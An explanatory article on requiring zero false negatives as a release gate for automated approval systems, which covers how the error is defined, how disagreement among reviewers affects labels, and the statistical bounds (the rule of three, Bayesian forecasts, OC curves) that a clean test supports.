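# Zero False Negatives as a Release Requirement for Automated Approval Systems

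## Automated approval and its two kinds of error

An automated approval system is software that receives cases, such as expense claims, payments, alerts or applications, and either approves each one without a person or escalates it to a human reviewer. Organisations install such systems because most cases are harmless, and having people confirm that is slow and expensive. Sooner or later, however, the software also approves a case that the organisation's stated policy requires a person to see first.

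Some organisations respond by requiring the software, before it goes into use, to pass a test in which it approves no case that a person should have reviewed. In statistical terms, this requirement is zero false negatives. Software that approves nothing meets it, so the requirement is not enough on its own. The term "false negative" has opposite meanings in different departments.

### From incoming case to decision

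A system can decide by fixed rules (escalate anything over $50), by a risk score, or by using a large language model to assess the case against the policy. With a score, the organisation picks a threshold, and the system escalates every case that scores above it. Many systems mix these methods.

OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design*, a worked guide for engineers, gives a simple example. It builds a system for a hypothetical company whose staff upload photographs of receipts for expense claims. One call to a language model turns the photograph into a structured record of the merchant, place, items, total and handwritten notes. A second call receives only that record and marks the receipt for audit if any of four conditions holds: the purchase is unrelated to travel, the total exceeds $50, the amounts do not add up, or someone has written an "X" on the receipt.

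On a test set of 20 receipts, an early version of this system made both kinds of error. It sent a car-parts shop receipt for a snow broom to audit, although the accounting experts considered the broom a fair travel expense for a driver. It also approved a receipt for tools from a home-improvement shop. The model had correctly marked the tools as unrelated to travel but failed to conclude that the receipt needed an audit.

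Commercial products work in much the same way. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, has a "Policy Agent" that, according to Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview*, reads the customer's written policy together with the receipt, merchant data, memo, attendees and trip details, then recommends approval, review or rejection. According to Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals*, the customer chooses when a recommendation to approve takes effect automatically, for example only below a certain amount or only for certain merchants, and can send everything else to people.

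Ramp has the model choose among the three categories instead of giving a numerical confidence score. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* argues that language models asked for their confidence tend to answer 70–80% whatever the case, so a threshold on that number would do little to distinguish between cases. Customers can also add hard limits, such as a dollar ceiling or a list of blocked vendors.

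The second illustration is a money-laundering alert. A bank's monitoring software raises an alert when a pattern of payments looks unusual, and an analyst either closes it as harmless or investigates. Here "approval" means closing the alert. *Approval before action*, an article on human oversight in finance by the software vendor Prove AI, distinguishes two arrangements. In the first, an AI agent drafts the narrative and nothing closes until a person accepts it. In the second, people receive only the exceptions. An analyst in the first arrangement may still close a bad case by mistake, but a person has at least had it on the screen. In the second, the software can close an alert that nobody ever reads, which is the failure a zero-false-negative requirement is meant to exclude.

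Sanctions screening, the third illustration, depends more on scores. Governments publish lists of people and companies with whom business is prohibited, and banks compare the names of customers and payees with those lists. Names vary in spelling, so the comparison has to be approximate. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a staff working paper from the US Federal Reserve, tested a system that works in stages:

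1. If the two names are identical, the system gives the pair a score of 100.
2. If they differ, a conventional text-matching formula rates their similarity from 0 to 100. Below 45 the system returns 0, and above 98 it returns 100.
3. For anything in between, a language model rates the pair.

The system then compares the final score with a threshold, which was between 80 and 95 in the main tests. Pairs that score above it count as matches, and a working bank sends those to a person. In the test data's hard cases, for example, "Havin Bank Ltd" is the same company as "Havin Bank Limited", but "Haven Banking Co." is a different one.

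Disagreement between two models can serve the same purpose as a score. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes an experiment in finding duplicate entries across watchlists. One language model decides whether a pair of entries is a duplicate, and a second looks for reasons to distrust that decision. If the two disagree, the pair goes back to manual review.

Apple's sanctions screening missed a listed company in 2015. In February of that year, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added a Slovenian software company to its sanctions list as "SIS d.o.o.", where "d.o.o." is the local equivalent of "Ltd". Apple sold the company's apps and screened its developers the same day. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple blamed the miss on its screening tool, which had failed to match the listed name with "SIS DOO"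 in Apple's own records. Those records also contained the address on OFAC's list. Apple identified the company only in February 2017, after improving the tool. It made 47 payments connected with the blocked apps and later settled for $466,912.

The opposite mistake is more routine. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* notes that software may flag transactions that have no connection with a sanctioned party, and that a person then has to do some research. The reviewer sees that error and can correct it on the spot, whereas nobody at Apple had an alert to review.

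### Which error is the false negative

Statisticians call a case "positive" when it belongs to the class that a test is looking for. For an automated approval system the natural choice is the class a person has to see, so a positive is a case needing review. Two errors follow:

- A **false negative** is a case needing review that the system approved automatically.
- A **false positive** is a case not needing review that the system escalated.

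The approved tools were a false negative, and the snow broom was a false positive. Both labels depend on a prior decision about which cases need review, and that decision is often disputed.

Several of the works above use compatible labels. In OpenAI's guide, a positive is a receipt that needs an audit, and in Allen and Hatfield it is a true match with a sanctioned name. *The Agentic Oversight Framework*, from the fraud and compliance software vendor Sardine, also counts the approval of a sanctioned individual as a false negative. But its false positive is the denial of a valid customer, which is considerably worse for that customer than a delay for manual review.

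Other teams build their software to find the harmless class, which can swap the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". Firms that screen names keep what OFAC calls a "false hit list" of people and companies whose details trigger mistaken matches. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2015) noted that some screening programs block future alerts on a match once someone has judged it false. An engineer measuring how well such a program recognises false hits may reasonably call a false hit "positive". Suppressing an alert on a real sanctions target is then a false *positive*. Likewise, if an approvals team treats "fit to approve" as the positive class, a wrongful approval is a false positive.

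Fraud teams differ further because their positive class is fraud. An honest claim that exceeds a spending limit may need review under the policy, but a fraud team would count it as a negative and record its escalation as a false alarm.

Under the reversed labels, "zero false negatives" means that the system never sends a reviewer a harmless case, and a system that approves everything satisfies it. A buyer and a vendor could therefore sign the same requirement and mean opposite things by it. The safest course is to describe the error in words. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) does roughly this with "falsely discounted positive matches", which is clumsy but hard to misread.

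### Ten thousand expense claims

Suppose a company receives 10,000 expense claims a month, and 200 of them need review under its policy. The other 9,800 could be approved without review. The prevalence, meaning the share of all incoming cases that need review, is 2%.

Now imagine a fairly good system. It escalates 190 of the 200 claims that need review and, by mistake, 490 of the 9,800 that do not. That makes 680 claims for the reviewers. The system approves the remaining 9,320, and ten of those are false negatives. Four measures describe this result:

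- **Miss rate**: false negatives divided by all cases needing review. 10 / 200 = 5%.
- **False-positive rate**: false positives divided by all cases not needing review. 490 / 9,800 = 5%.
- **Error rate among approvals**: false negatives divided by all automatically approved cases. 10 / 9,320 = 0.11%. Statisticians also call this the false omission rate.
- **Automation rate**: the share of all incoming cases decided without a person. 9,320 / 10,000 = 93.2%.

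The miss rate and the error rate among approvals count the same ten claims, but the miss rate is nearly fifty times higher because it divides by the few claims that needed review, while the error rate divides by the many that the system approved. A vendor who advertises an error rate of about 0.1% and an auditor who complains that the system misses one bad claim in twenty can both be right. Technical papers often report recall instead of the miss rate, usually alongside precision, and neither is the error rate among approvals. Recall is 100% minus the miss rate, or 95% here. Precision is the share of escalated claims that did need review, which is 190 out of 680, or 28%.

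Two systems that need no intelligence, one that approves every claim and one that escalates every claim, show how informative the measures are. In the table, accuracy is the share of all claims that a system handles correctly.

| | Approve everything | The imagined system | Escalate everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| False positives | 0 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Miss rate | 100% | 5% | 0% |
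| False-positive rate | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Error rate among approvals | 2% | 0.11% | undefined (no approvals) |
| Automation rate | 100% | 93.2% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 95% | 2% |

A system that approved every claim would be 98% accurate but would catch none of the 200 claims that need review. It would score higher on accuracy than the imagined system, which finds 190 of them. This distortion grows as cases needing review become rarer, and in sanctions screening they appear to be very rare. Of the firms that told the FCA in 2024–25 that they screen automatically, 95% had identified no true match among their clients since 2022, though that figure doesn't account for matches the firms missed. If true matches are that rare, a system that approved every client would be close to 100% accurate.

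Escalating every claim, by contrast, produces no false negatives and 9,800 false positives. It meets the zero-false-negative target, but people still have to read all 10,000 claims, as they did before the company bought the software.

A little algebra shows how much the target leaves open. Write *p* for the prevalence, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

automation rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p* × *m*.

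With no false negatives, *m* is zero, so the last term disappears and the automation rate is (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). For the expense claims, this rate ranges from 0%, when the system escalates every claim, to 98%, when it escalates only the 200 that need review. A system anywhere in this range can have zero false negatives, so announcing the target is useful only if the company also states the automation rate.

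### The release gate

A release gate, or ship gate, is a test that a system must pass before deployment. The idea comes from ordinary software engineering, where a failed test blocks a new version. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends running automated gates before human approval, so that they catch regressions before the approvers see them.

Most gates tolerate some errors. *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes one that grew out of work with a large bank. To pass, a language model had to answer at least 85% of 150 questions about company filings correctly, which allowed 22 wrong answers. The model gave 28 wrong answers, a score of 81.3%, and failed.

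The same project has a second kind of gate, which requires a system that drafts client updates to score 100% on compliance. A single prohibited phrase, such as "guaranteed returns", fails the entire run. Seven of the ten briefs in the test set are written to provoke a violation.

A zero requirement can also apply to severe errors only. The analyst firm IDC (2026) includes "zero high-severity overrides" among its conditions for reducing human review of work such as rating supplier risk, along with at least 98% agreement over a statistically significant volume of cases. An override occurs when a reviewer reverses the system's decision. Unlike a zero-false-negative gate, the override condition allows minor disagreements.

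The gate for an automated approval system, in one sentence, is this: *the organisation may put the system into use only if, in a test on cases whose need for review it has settled beforehand, the system automatically approves none of the cases that need review.*

Taken literally, the requirement is only that the system produce zero false negatives on one test. It doesn't guarantee the same result on next month's claims, and a system that escalates every claim would meet it. A company can rule out such a system by adding a second condition, for instance that the system must also approve at least 70% of an ordinary month's claims without human review. The claims need to come from an ordinary month because a test set with too many difficult cases would make the automation rate much lower than it would be in use.

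## Which cases need human review

The company with 10,000 expense claims had 200 that needed review under the criteria it chose. If it had chosen different criteria, the same software approving the same claims would have produced a different number of false negatives, possibly none.

### Three definitions and four hard cases

An organisation can mean at least three things when it says that a case needs review:

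- *Written rule*: a rule in the policy applies to the case, for example because the amount exceeds a limit.
- *Reviewer's judgement*: a qualified reviewer would want to see the case before anyone approves it.
- *Later harm*: the case turns out to have done damage, for example because the company paid a fraudster.

The organisation's choice of definition doesn't affect most cases. A $20 taxi fare from the airport, for example, needs no review under any of the definitions. The four cases below are harder. Suppose an automated approval system approved all of them.

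A company requires human review of every expense claim over $50, and an employee claims a $96 suitcase as two $48 items. Neither claim breaks the written rule, so approving them automatically is not a false negative under that rule. A reviewer would have reason to ask about the claims only if they saw both together. The split harmed the company only if it would otherwise have refused to pay for the suitcase.

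Banks call the equivalent trick structuring, in which a customer divides cash deposits to stay below the amount that the bank must report. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, notes that a bank's filter may flag only daily cash above $10,000 and so miss deposits slightly below it. The company could fix its own rule by adding up claims from the same employee and merchant. Escalating everything near the limit is cruder and catches many honest people. Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* advised banks to check whether their monitoring rules treat any transaction near $10,000 as inherently suspicious, although structuring itself remains illegal.

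In *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2023) gave 80 money-laundering specialists a description of a hospital director who visited his bank about every ten days with a stack of patients' cheques and cashed about $8,990 each time. Of the specialists, 51% thought this suspicious and 49% did not. The researchers based the description on a real prosecution that ended in a conviction. Approving the transactions was a false negative under the later-harm standard, but not under the written rule if the bank had no rule about such sums. Under the reviewer's-judgement standard, the answer depends on which specialist the bank asks.

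A supplier might bill for work that nobody did, using an invoice with a genuine order number, the usual amount and the usual bank account. Everyone who might review the invoice would approve it, so escalating it would not prevent the harm. Approving it counts as a false negative only if false negatives are defined by later harm.

Finally, suppose an employee takes a $58 taxi home after a late meeting. The fare is over the $50 limit, but the company would have paid it without objection. This is a false negative under the written rule but not under the other two definitions, unless the reviewer enforces the limit strictly.

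| Case approved automatically | Written rule | Reviewer's judgement | Later harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcase split into two $48 claims | No | Yes, if the reviewer sees both | Only if the purchase was improper |
| Cheques that divided the specialists | No | Depends on the reviewer | Yes |
| Fraudulent invoice that looked regular | No | No | Yes |
| $58 taxi over a $50 limit | Yes | Probably not | No |

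None of the four cases is a false negative under all three definitions, so a vendor who tests against the written rule and a customer who worries about fraud will disagree about whether the system passed, even if they agree on the facts.

For a release gate, later harm is the least practical way to define which cases need review. The organisation needs the correct answers before the test, but harm is discovered late, and often only in cases that somebody reviewed. Written rules give an answer immediately, and ordinary code can enforce a simple amount limit. But some rules need interpretation, as the snow broom example in OpenAI's guide showed. The engineers later told the model that travel expenses include anything "reasonably required" for business travel, which helps, but people can still disagree about what "reasonably" means.

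US anti-money-laundering rules rely on judgement. According to FFIEC, a bank must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they may involve illegal activity, and it need not confirm the underlying crime. An organisation writing a policy for automated approval could sensibly combine rules with judgement by requiring review if a listed rule applies or if qualified reviewers would want to see the case. It can still use later harm to identify missing rules. The weakness of this approach is that qualified reviewers disagree.

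### How much specialists disagree

FFIEC calls the decision to report suspicious activity "an inherently subjective judgment". Ogbeide and colleagues measured this subjectivity in 80 commercial bank specialists with an average of 6.7 years' experience in anti-money-laundering work. Each specialist read the same twelve short descriptions of customers and transactions, drawn from real criminal cases, six of which had ended in a conviction for money laundering. For each description, they answered yes or no to whether there was suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction, and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

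Of their 960 answers, 481 matched the verdict, about what random guessing would produce. Their average confidence was about 69%. A comparison group of 75 business students with no experience of the work matched the verdict 51% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The spread of answers matters more than the score to anyone who needs reference labels. A majority of the specialists answered yes in all twelve cases, but that majority ranged from 51% to 80%, so two specialists picked at random would have disagreed about 43% of the time. A test that treated the majority answer as correct would therefore contain twelve cases needing review, while one that used the verdicts would contain six.

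The specialists said yes about 66% of the time, whether or not the trial had ended in a conviction. But the verdict may be the wrong standard for judging their answers. In one case, a money-transfer business deposited $3.7 million in cash in more than 400 transactions and sent most of it to Pakistan. The trial ended without a conviction, but 76% of the specialists found the activity suspicious, and almost any compliance department would want someone to look at that account.

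The study probably overstates the disagreement a bank would meet when labelling its own cases. Participants could not ask for more records, and they were asked about convictions, not whether a case needed human review. Ogbeide and colleagues advise caution because nobody had validated this format for money-laundering work. They also point out that authorities rarely tell banks what became of their reports, so even experienced staff have little chance to learn from their mistakes. Even if the true rate of disagreement were a quarter of what the study found, one reviewer's opinion would be an unreliable basis for a test that a system can fail on a single case.

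Published agreement figures can hide the problem when cases needing review are rare. Two reviewers who each picked 2% of the expense claims at random would agree on 96% of them, simply because both would leave most claims alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

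Whether a system has zero false negatives can depend on who labeled the cases. In *AStockArena* (2026), a study of financial decisions by AI agents, two sets of coherence ratings for 1,293 decisions matched on 94.4% of them. Chance alone would have produced 89.1% agreement, so kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.49. The label "partially coherent" was given to 15 decisions in the first set and 77 in the second, with ten in common. If that label had meant "needs review", a system that escalated only the first set's 15 decisions would have had no false negatives measured against the first set and 67 measured against the second.

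### Turning opinions into reference labels

The usual remedy is to have two people label each case without seeing each other's answers, then have someone resolve any disagreements. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes such a procedure for software that reads invoices, bank statements and similar documents. The paper contains no experimental results, but its procedure could be applied to approvals fairly easily.

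Lonkar asks the person who settles a disagreement, the adjudicator, to classify its cause as well as pick an answer. There are four possibilities, here with examples from expense claims:

- One annotator made a mistake, such as overlooking the second page of a receipt.
- The evidence is ambiguous. A pen mark might be an "X" or a tick.
- The labelling instructions are ambiguous, as they were for the snow broom.
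- The document contradicts itself, for instance because its total does not match its lines.

The remedy depends on why the annotators disagreed. If one made a simple mistake, the adjudicator corrects that label. If the instructions were unclear, the organisation has to clarify its policy and check every similar case, including those on which both annotators agreed. Lonkar also wants evaluators to keep both original answers with the final one, so that anyone can later see how many labels were close calls.

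For cases that remain unsettled after all this, Lonkar recommends a separate "ambiguous" status instead of an invented answer. Evaluators should then report what share of the test set is ambiguous and how often the system rightly declined to decide. An automated approval system declines to decide by escalating the case to a person. The cautious policy is to require escalation of every ambiguous case, since disagreement among experts is a fairly good reason for human review. Leaving ambiguous cases out of the test set makes the test cleaner but also easier. However, under a requirement of zero false negatives, the cautious policy can let one doubtful label force the threshold down for every case.

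Double labelling is expensive, and OpenAI's guide describes a cheaper method. The engineers run unlabelled receipts through an early version of the system and ask experts to correct the output. Correcting a draft is faster than writing a label from scratch, but the expert sees the system's answer first. If the expert and the system both miss the same faint "X", the answer key contains the system's mistake, and the test will count a wrongful approval as correct. For a release gate, it would be safer if people who have not seen the system's answer labelled at least the cases marked "no review needed".

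Past decisions are another tempting source of labels, but they record whether the bank reported a customer, not whether the case needed human review. When a committee makes that decision, FFIEC expects the bank to have a clearly defined process for resolving differences of opinion and to document the specific reason for the decision, even when the bank decides not to report. An analyst may spend an hour on an alert, find an innocent explanation and close it, and still be sure that a person had to look. An organisation that labels all closed alerts as "no review needed" will therefore undercount the cases needing review, which makes the release requirement easier for its system to meet.

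### Severity classes

Even in a well-labelled test, a missing list of dinner guests and a payment to a sanctioned company each count as one false negative. Few organisations consider these errors equally serious, and many would accept some missing guest lists. They can sort cases into severity classes and, like IDC, require zero false negatives only for the serious ones.

Lonkar proposes five classes for errors in reading documents. C0 is cosmetic, C1 is descriptive with low impact, and C2 matters to operations. C3 is financially material or critical to someone's identity, and C4 is critical for safety, compliance or legal reasons. The class depends on what the organisation does with the information. A misread date is C2 in a search index but C4 if it determines a filing deadline.

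An expense department might put a payment to a sanctioned party in C4, an invoice with new bank details for an old supplier in C3, and the missing guest list in C1. It could require zero false negatives in C3 and C4 but tolerate a small miss rate in C1. Each class with a zero requirement needs its own test. Lonkar proves that a weighted average can rank one system above another that handles critical cases better, much as the system that approved every claim scored higher on accuracy.

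Severity classes also make the gate easier to pass, which is the main objection to them. If the company declares 40 of its 200 claims critical, and the ten claims its system missed are all among the other 160, the system that failed last week will pass this week. Nobody is safer, because it would still approve exactly the same claims. The same objection applies to any narrowing of what "needing review" means, including replacing reviewers' judgement with a few written rules.

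The standard reply is that the organisation should settle the classes of cases in writing before the test. Lonkar insists on this for classes, weights and limits. It prevents the worst abuse, in which a team finds a false negative and then reclassifies the case as non-critical, but it doesn't stop a team from writing an undemanding list at the outset. To prevent that, someone who doesn't answer for the automation rate should approve the list, and the organisation should report the false negatives in every class, including those where it tolerates some. Similarly, FFIEC tells bank examiners that the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels".

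The definition of which cases need human review can be improved, but changing it requires a new test. After the system in OpenAI's guide wrongly approved the receipt for tools, the engineers rewrote the model's instructions and kept the experts' answer that it needed review. They could have removed the false negative without improving the system by relabelling the tools as a travel expense.

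## What a test with no false negatives shows

Suppose the company with 10,000 expense claims a month settles its definition, installs a better version of the software and tests it on a new month of claims. The system escalates all 200 claims that need review. The vendor reports zero false negatives, and the finance director asks how many claims the system will wrongly approve next year.

The vendor's "zero" could mean four things:

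- *None observed*: the system approved none of the cases needing review in this test.
- *A bounded rate*: the system's miss rate is below a stated figure, at a stated confidence.
- *None expected in a year*: the company can plan on a year of use without a miss.
- *None possible*: a fixed rule blocks the approval.

The test establishes the first claim. The second follows by a short calculation, provided the test cases are independent. The third requires far more test cases than this company has, and the fourth depends on the software's code.

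Even the first claim requires checking that the test ran. *Silent Success* (2026) collects nine incidents in which someone mistook weak evidence for strong evidence, including a release gate that passed on checks it had never run and one mistake that the author made while writing the paper. A gate that only counts misses will report zero if the file of test cases fails to load. In seven of the nine incidents, a single query, command or comparison would have settled the matter. The equivalent for an approval system is to report the number of misses along with how many cases needing review it decided, since "0 of 200" is easier to check than "0" alone.

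### From a clean test to a bound

Surgeons faced this problem earlier, during the boom in endoscopic surgery, when some claimed series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) that a complication missing from a series can still happen, and gave a simple formula for how common it might be.

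The formula comes from asking how often a flawed system would pass. Suppose a system misses each case needing review with probability *m*, independently of the others. It handles one case correctly with probability 1 − *m*, and *n* cases in a row with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If *m* is 1% and *n* is 50, that is about 60%, so a clean test of 50 cases is no surprise from such a system. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The upper confidence bound, *U*, is the miss rate at which a clean test would happen with only some small probability α, usually 5%:

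(1 − *U*)ⁿ = α, and therefore *U* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

Lonkar states as a formal proposition that, under independent sampling, zero observed errors never give an upper bound of zero. When *U* is small, ln(1 − *U*) is close to −*U*, so *U* is roughly −ln(α) / *n*. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Each month the company receives 200 claims that need review, or 2,400 a year. The last column below shows how many of those it would wrongly approve if the miss rate equaled the bound.

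| Cases needing review, none missed | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Misses a year at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 140 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 36 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 24 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4 |

The clean test is therefore compatible with up to 36 wrongly approved claims a year. To lower that limit to two or three, the company would need 2,995 clean cases, and it takes fifteen months to receive that many. Lonkar uses 2,995 as an illustration and says it is not a sample size to recommend everywhere.

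The confidence interval taught in most introductory statistics courses fails when a test finds no false negatives. It adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, which is calculated from the observed rate, so an observed miss rate of 0% is reported as 0%, plus or minus 0%. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) notes, in an evaluation of a small language model, that this method reports no uncertainty when no false release has been observed.

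US bank examiners use the exact formula. *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sets the sample size at 59 items to show with 95% confidence that an exception rate is no higher than 5%, and at 299 to show that it is no higher than 1%. The required number doesn't depend on how many items the bank has. Even when a rule tolerates no exceptions, the handbook requires examiners to pick a small non-zero rate to test against, because they cannot rule out a non-zero rate unless they examine every item. The expense company could have people read all 10,000 of last month's claims, but it can't check next month's claims this way because they don't exist yet.

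The *n* in the formula is the number of cases needing review. The company's test covered 10,000 claims, and a vendor might divide 3 by 10,000 and announce an error rate below 0.03%. That bound is correct for wrongful approvals as a share of *all* claims, and at 120,000 claims a year it gives the same limit of 36 wrongful approvals. But a reader who mistakes it for the miss rate will think the system is fifty times better than the test has shown.

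Parts of a test need the same care. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety specialists, notes that these specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients as well as to whole trials. If 60 of 300 clean cases belong to the company's most serious class, the bound for that class is 4.9%, although the bound for all 300 cases is 1.0%.

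Setting several bounds at once also requires more confidence in each. Lonkar points out that separate 95% bounds for several gates do not give a joint 95% guarantee. If five severity classes each have a bound with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. The simplest remedy is to split a 5% allowance equally among the classes, so that each bound is set at 99% confidence. In the OCC's table, this raises the sample needed for a 1% limit from 299 cases to 459 in each class.

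### A year without a miss

The bound is pessimistic, so a company that uses it as a forecast will usually expect too many misses. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent had caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and few doctors would guess that the new one was twelve times worse after seeing no serious reactions to it.

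Winkler and his co-authors prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test result with a prior, meaning how likely each possible rate seemed before the test. They assumed that the new agent would on average be as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its rate was under 0.75%. After the 167 patients, they estimated a 0.022% chance that the next patient would react, about an eightieth of the bound.

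The expense company can forecast its misses in the same way. If it starts by treating every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after 300 clean cases, the expected miss rate is 1/302, or about eight misses a year, compared with 24 at the bound. The chance of a year with no misses is 11%. After 2,995 clean cases, the company can expect 0.8 misses a year and has a 56% chance of none.

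These forecasts depend heavily on the prior. Statisticians have more than one standard prior for expressing no opinion, and although the choice hardly matters in most problems, it does when no events have been observed. After 300 clean cases, switching to the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, lowers the forecast from eight misses to four. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use a prior that reflects what they know.

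This is good advice for a drug with a well-documented predecessor. But a new version of a language model may have no comparable record, and the person who chooses the prior may also want to release the system. A hopeful prior could then influence the forecast more than the test results do. It seems safer to use the upper bound for the release decision and keep the Bayesian forecast for budgeting.

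The bound can still mislead in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the researchers' own estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The bound was cautious about the test because it assumed a higher false-positive rate, but that assumption lowered the estimate of the child's risk.

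"None expected in a year" is therefore a much stronger claim than it sounds. Even if the company knew its miss rate exactly, that rate would have to be about 0.002% for 95% of years to pass without a miss. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the company would have to test roughly 140,000 cases needing review, or 58 years' worth, without a miss. If the claim means only that the company should average less than one miss a year, the test would need about 7,200 such cases without a miss, or three years' worth.

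### Approvals that a fixed rule blocks

For some cases the company can get stronger evidence without sampling. A fixed rule, such as one of Ramp's dollar ceilings or blocked-vendor lists, applies whatever the model concludes. Engineers can establish that the system cannot automatically approve a claim recorded at more than $50 by inspecting the rule, trying amounts on either side of the limit and confirming that every route to approval applies the rule. The last step matters most in practice, because an import tool or a bulk-approval button may bypass it.

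The guarantee covers only the cases that the rule covers. It doesn't apply when an employee splits the cost of a suitcase into two $48 claims, or claims a $40 dinner with someone on a sanctions list.

It also depends on the inputs, because the code compares the limit with the amount in the record, which may not be the amount on the receipt. Lonkar's examples of serious reading errors include turning "1,250.00" into "12,500.00", dropping a minus sign and attaching an amount to the wrong invoice. The first error would send a small claim to a reviewer unnecessarily, but the reverse error would let a 12,500 claim pass a limit of 5,000. If the software reads the European notation "1.250,00 EUR" by American conventions, it may record a claim for 1.25, which is well under $50.

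Matching on identifiers can also fail. At Apple, a rule that blocks every exact match with the sanctions list would have worked without error and still let "SIS DOO" through, because that name did not exactly match the entry on the list.

Arithmetic checks catch some of these errors. One of Lonkar's invented invoices has a subtotal of 60,750.00, tax of 10,772.50 and a total of 71,522.50. If the software reads the total as 7,152.25, the subtotal and tax no longer add up to it, and a second rule can escalate the invoice. But if the software misplaces the decimal point the same way in all three numbers, they still add up. Lonkar therefore treats such checks as a supplement to comparing each value with the image.

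The accurate version of the fourth claim is that the system cannot automatically approve a claim whose *recorded* amount exceeds $50. The company can estimate how often the record is wrong only by sampling, using the same formula as before. If it samples 2,995 receipts for more than $50 and the software recorded every one as over the limit, it can be 95% confident that the software records at most 0.1% of such receipts as within the limit. Amounts that come straight from the card network don't have to be read from a photograph, so this part of the guarantee is stronger for card payments than for receipts.

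### How often the gate is wrong

A release gate makes errors of its own. It can pass a system that misses too much or fail one that is good enough. Engineers who inspect batches of manufactured goods call the chances of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. As *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* explains, they plot the probability of acceptance against the share of defective items, in what they call an operating characteristic curve. For a gate that allows no misses, the curve is simply (1 − *m*)ⁿ:

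| True miss rate | Passes 50 cases | Passes 300 cases | Passes 2,995 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 4.9% | <0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 74.1% | 5.0% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 74.1% |
| 0.0035% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.0% |

The 50-case test offers weak protection. A system that misses 1% of cases needing review would miss 24 of the company's claims a year, yet it would pass the test about 60% of the time. If several vendors submitted such systems, most would probably get a perfect score.

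A test with 2,995 cases has the opposite problem, because it can fail a system that meets the company's limit. If the limit is 0.1%, a system with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% meets it but fails the test 95% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a system needs a miss rate of about 0.0035%, which at this company is one miss every twelve years. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a system is over the limit. One miss in 2,995 doesn't show that the system is within the limit either, because the observed rate is only 0.03% but the upper bound is about 0.16%.

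Gates that tolerate errors have the same difficulty with small samples. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated gates that compare a new version of an AI system with the old one, running each scenario 1,000 times with test sets of 20 to 200 cases. A simple gate, which accepted the new version if its score was no more than three percentage points below the old one's, let through 29% to 42% of worse versions. A Bayesian gate let through 22% to 35%, but also held back slightly more of the improved versions. These percentages don't apply to a zero-miss gate, which has a different pass rule.

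Allowing a third result is one way to avoid reading too much into a small test. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* calculates both a lower and an upper bound and fixes a rule with three outcomes in advance, so that a small number of releases does not automatically count as success or failure. For the expense company, the result could be "pass" if the upper bound is below the limit, "fail" if the lower bound is above it, and "undecided" otherwise. With a limit of 1% and 100 test cases, four or more misses would be a fail and zero to three would be undecided, so the system could not pass. An ordinary zero-miss gate would have approved it after 100 clean cases, even though the upper bound would be 3.0%.

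### Cases that fail together

All the figures so far assume that cases are independent, meaning that a miss on one doesn't change the chance of a miss on another. Invoices from one supplier usually aren't independent. They share a template, so if the software reads the total from the wrong field on one, it will probably do so on all of them. Alerts on one customer share the customer's profile, so a model that has wrongly classified the customer as low-risk may close them all.

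Suppose the 300 clean cases are ten invoices from each of 30 suppliers, and the software always handles a supplier's invoices either all correctly or all wrongly. The test then consists of 30 trials. The 95% bound is 9.5% instead of 1.0%, which for the expense company means 228 possible misses a year instead of 24. The gate is also much easier to pass. A system that fails on 5% of suppliers has a 21% chance of a clean result, compared with about one in five million if the 300 cases were independent.

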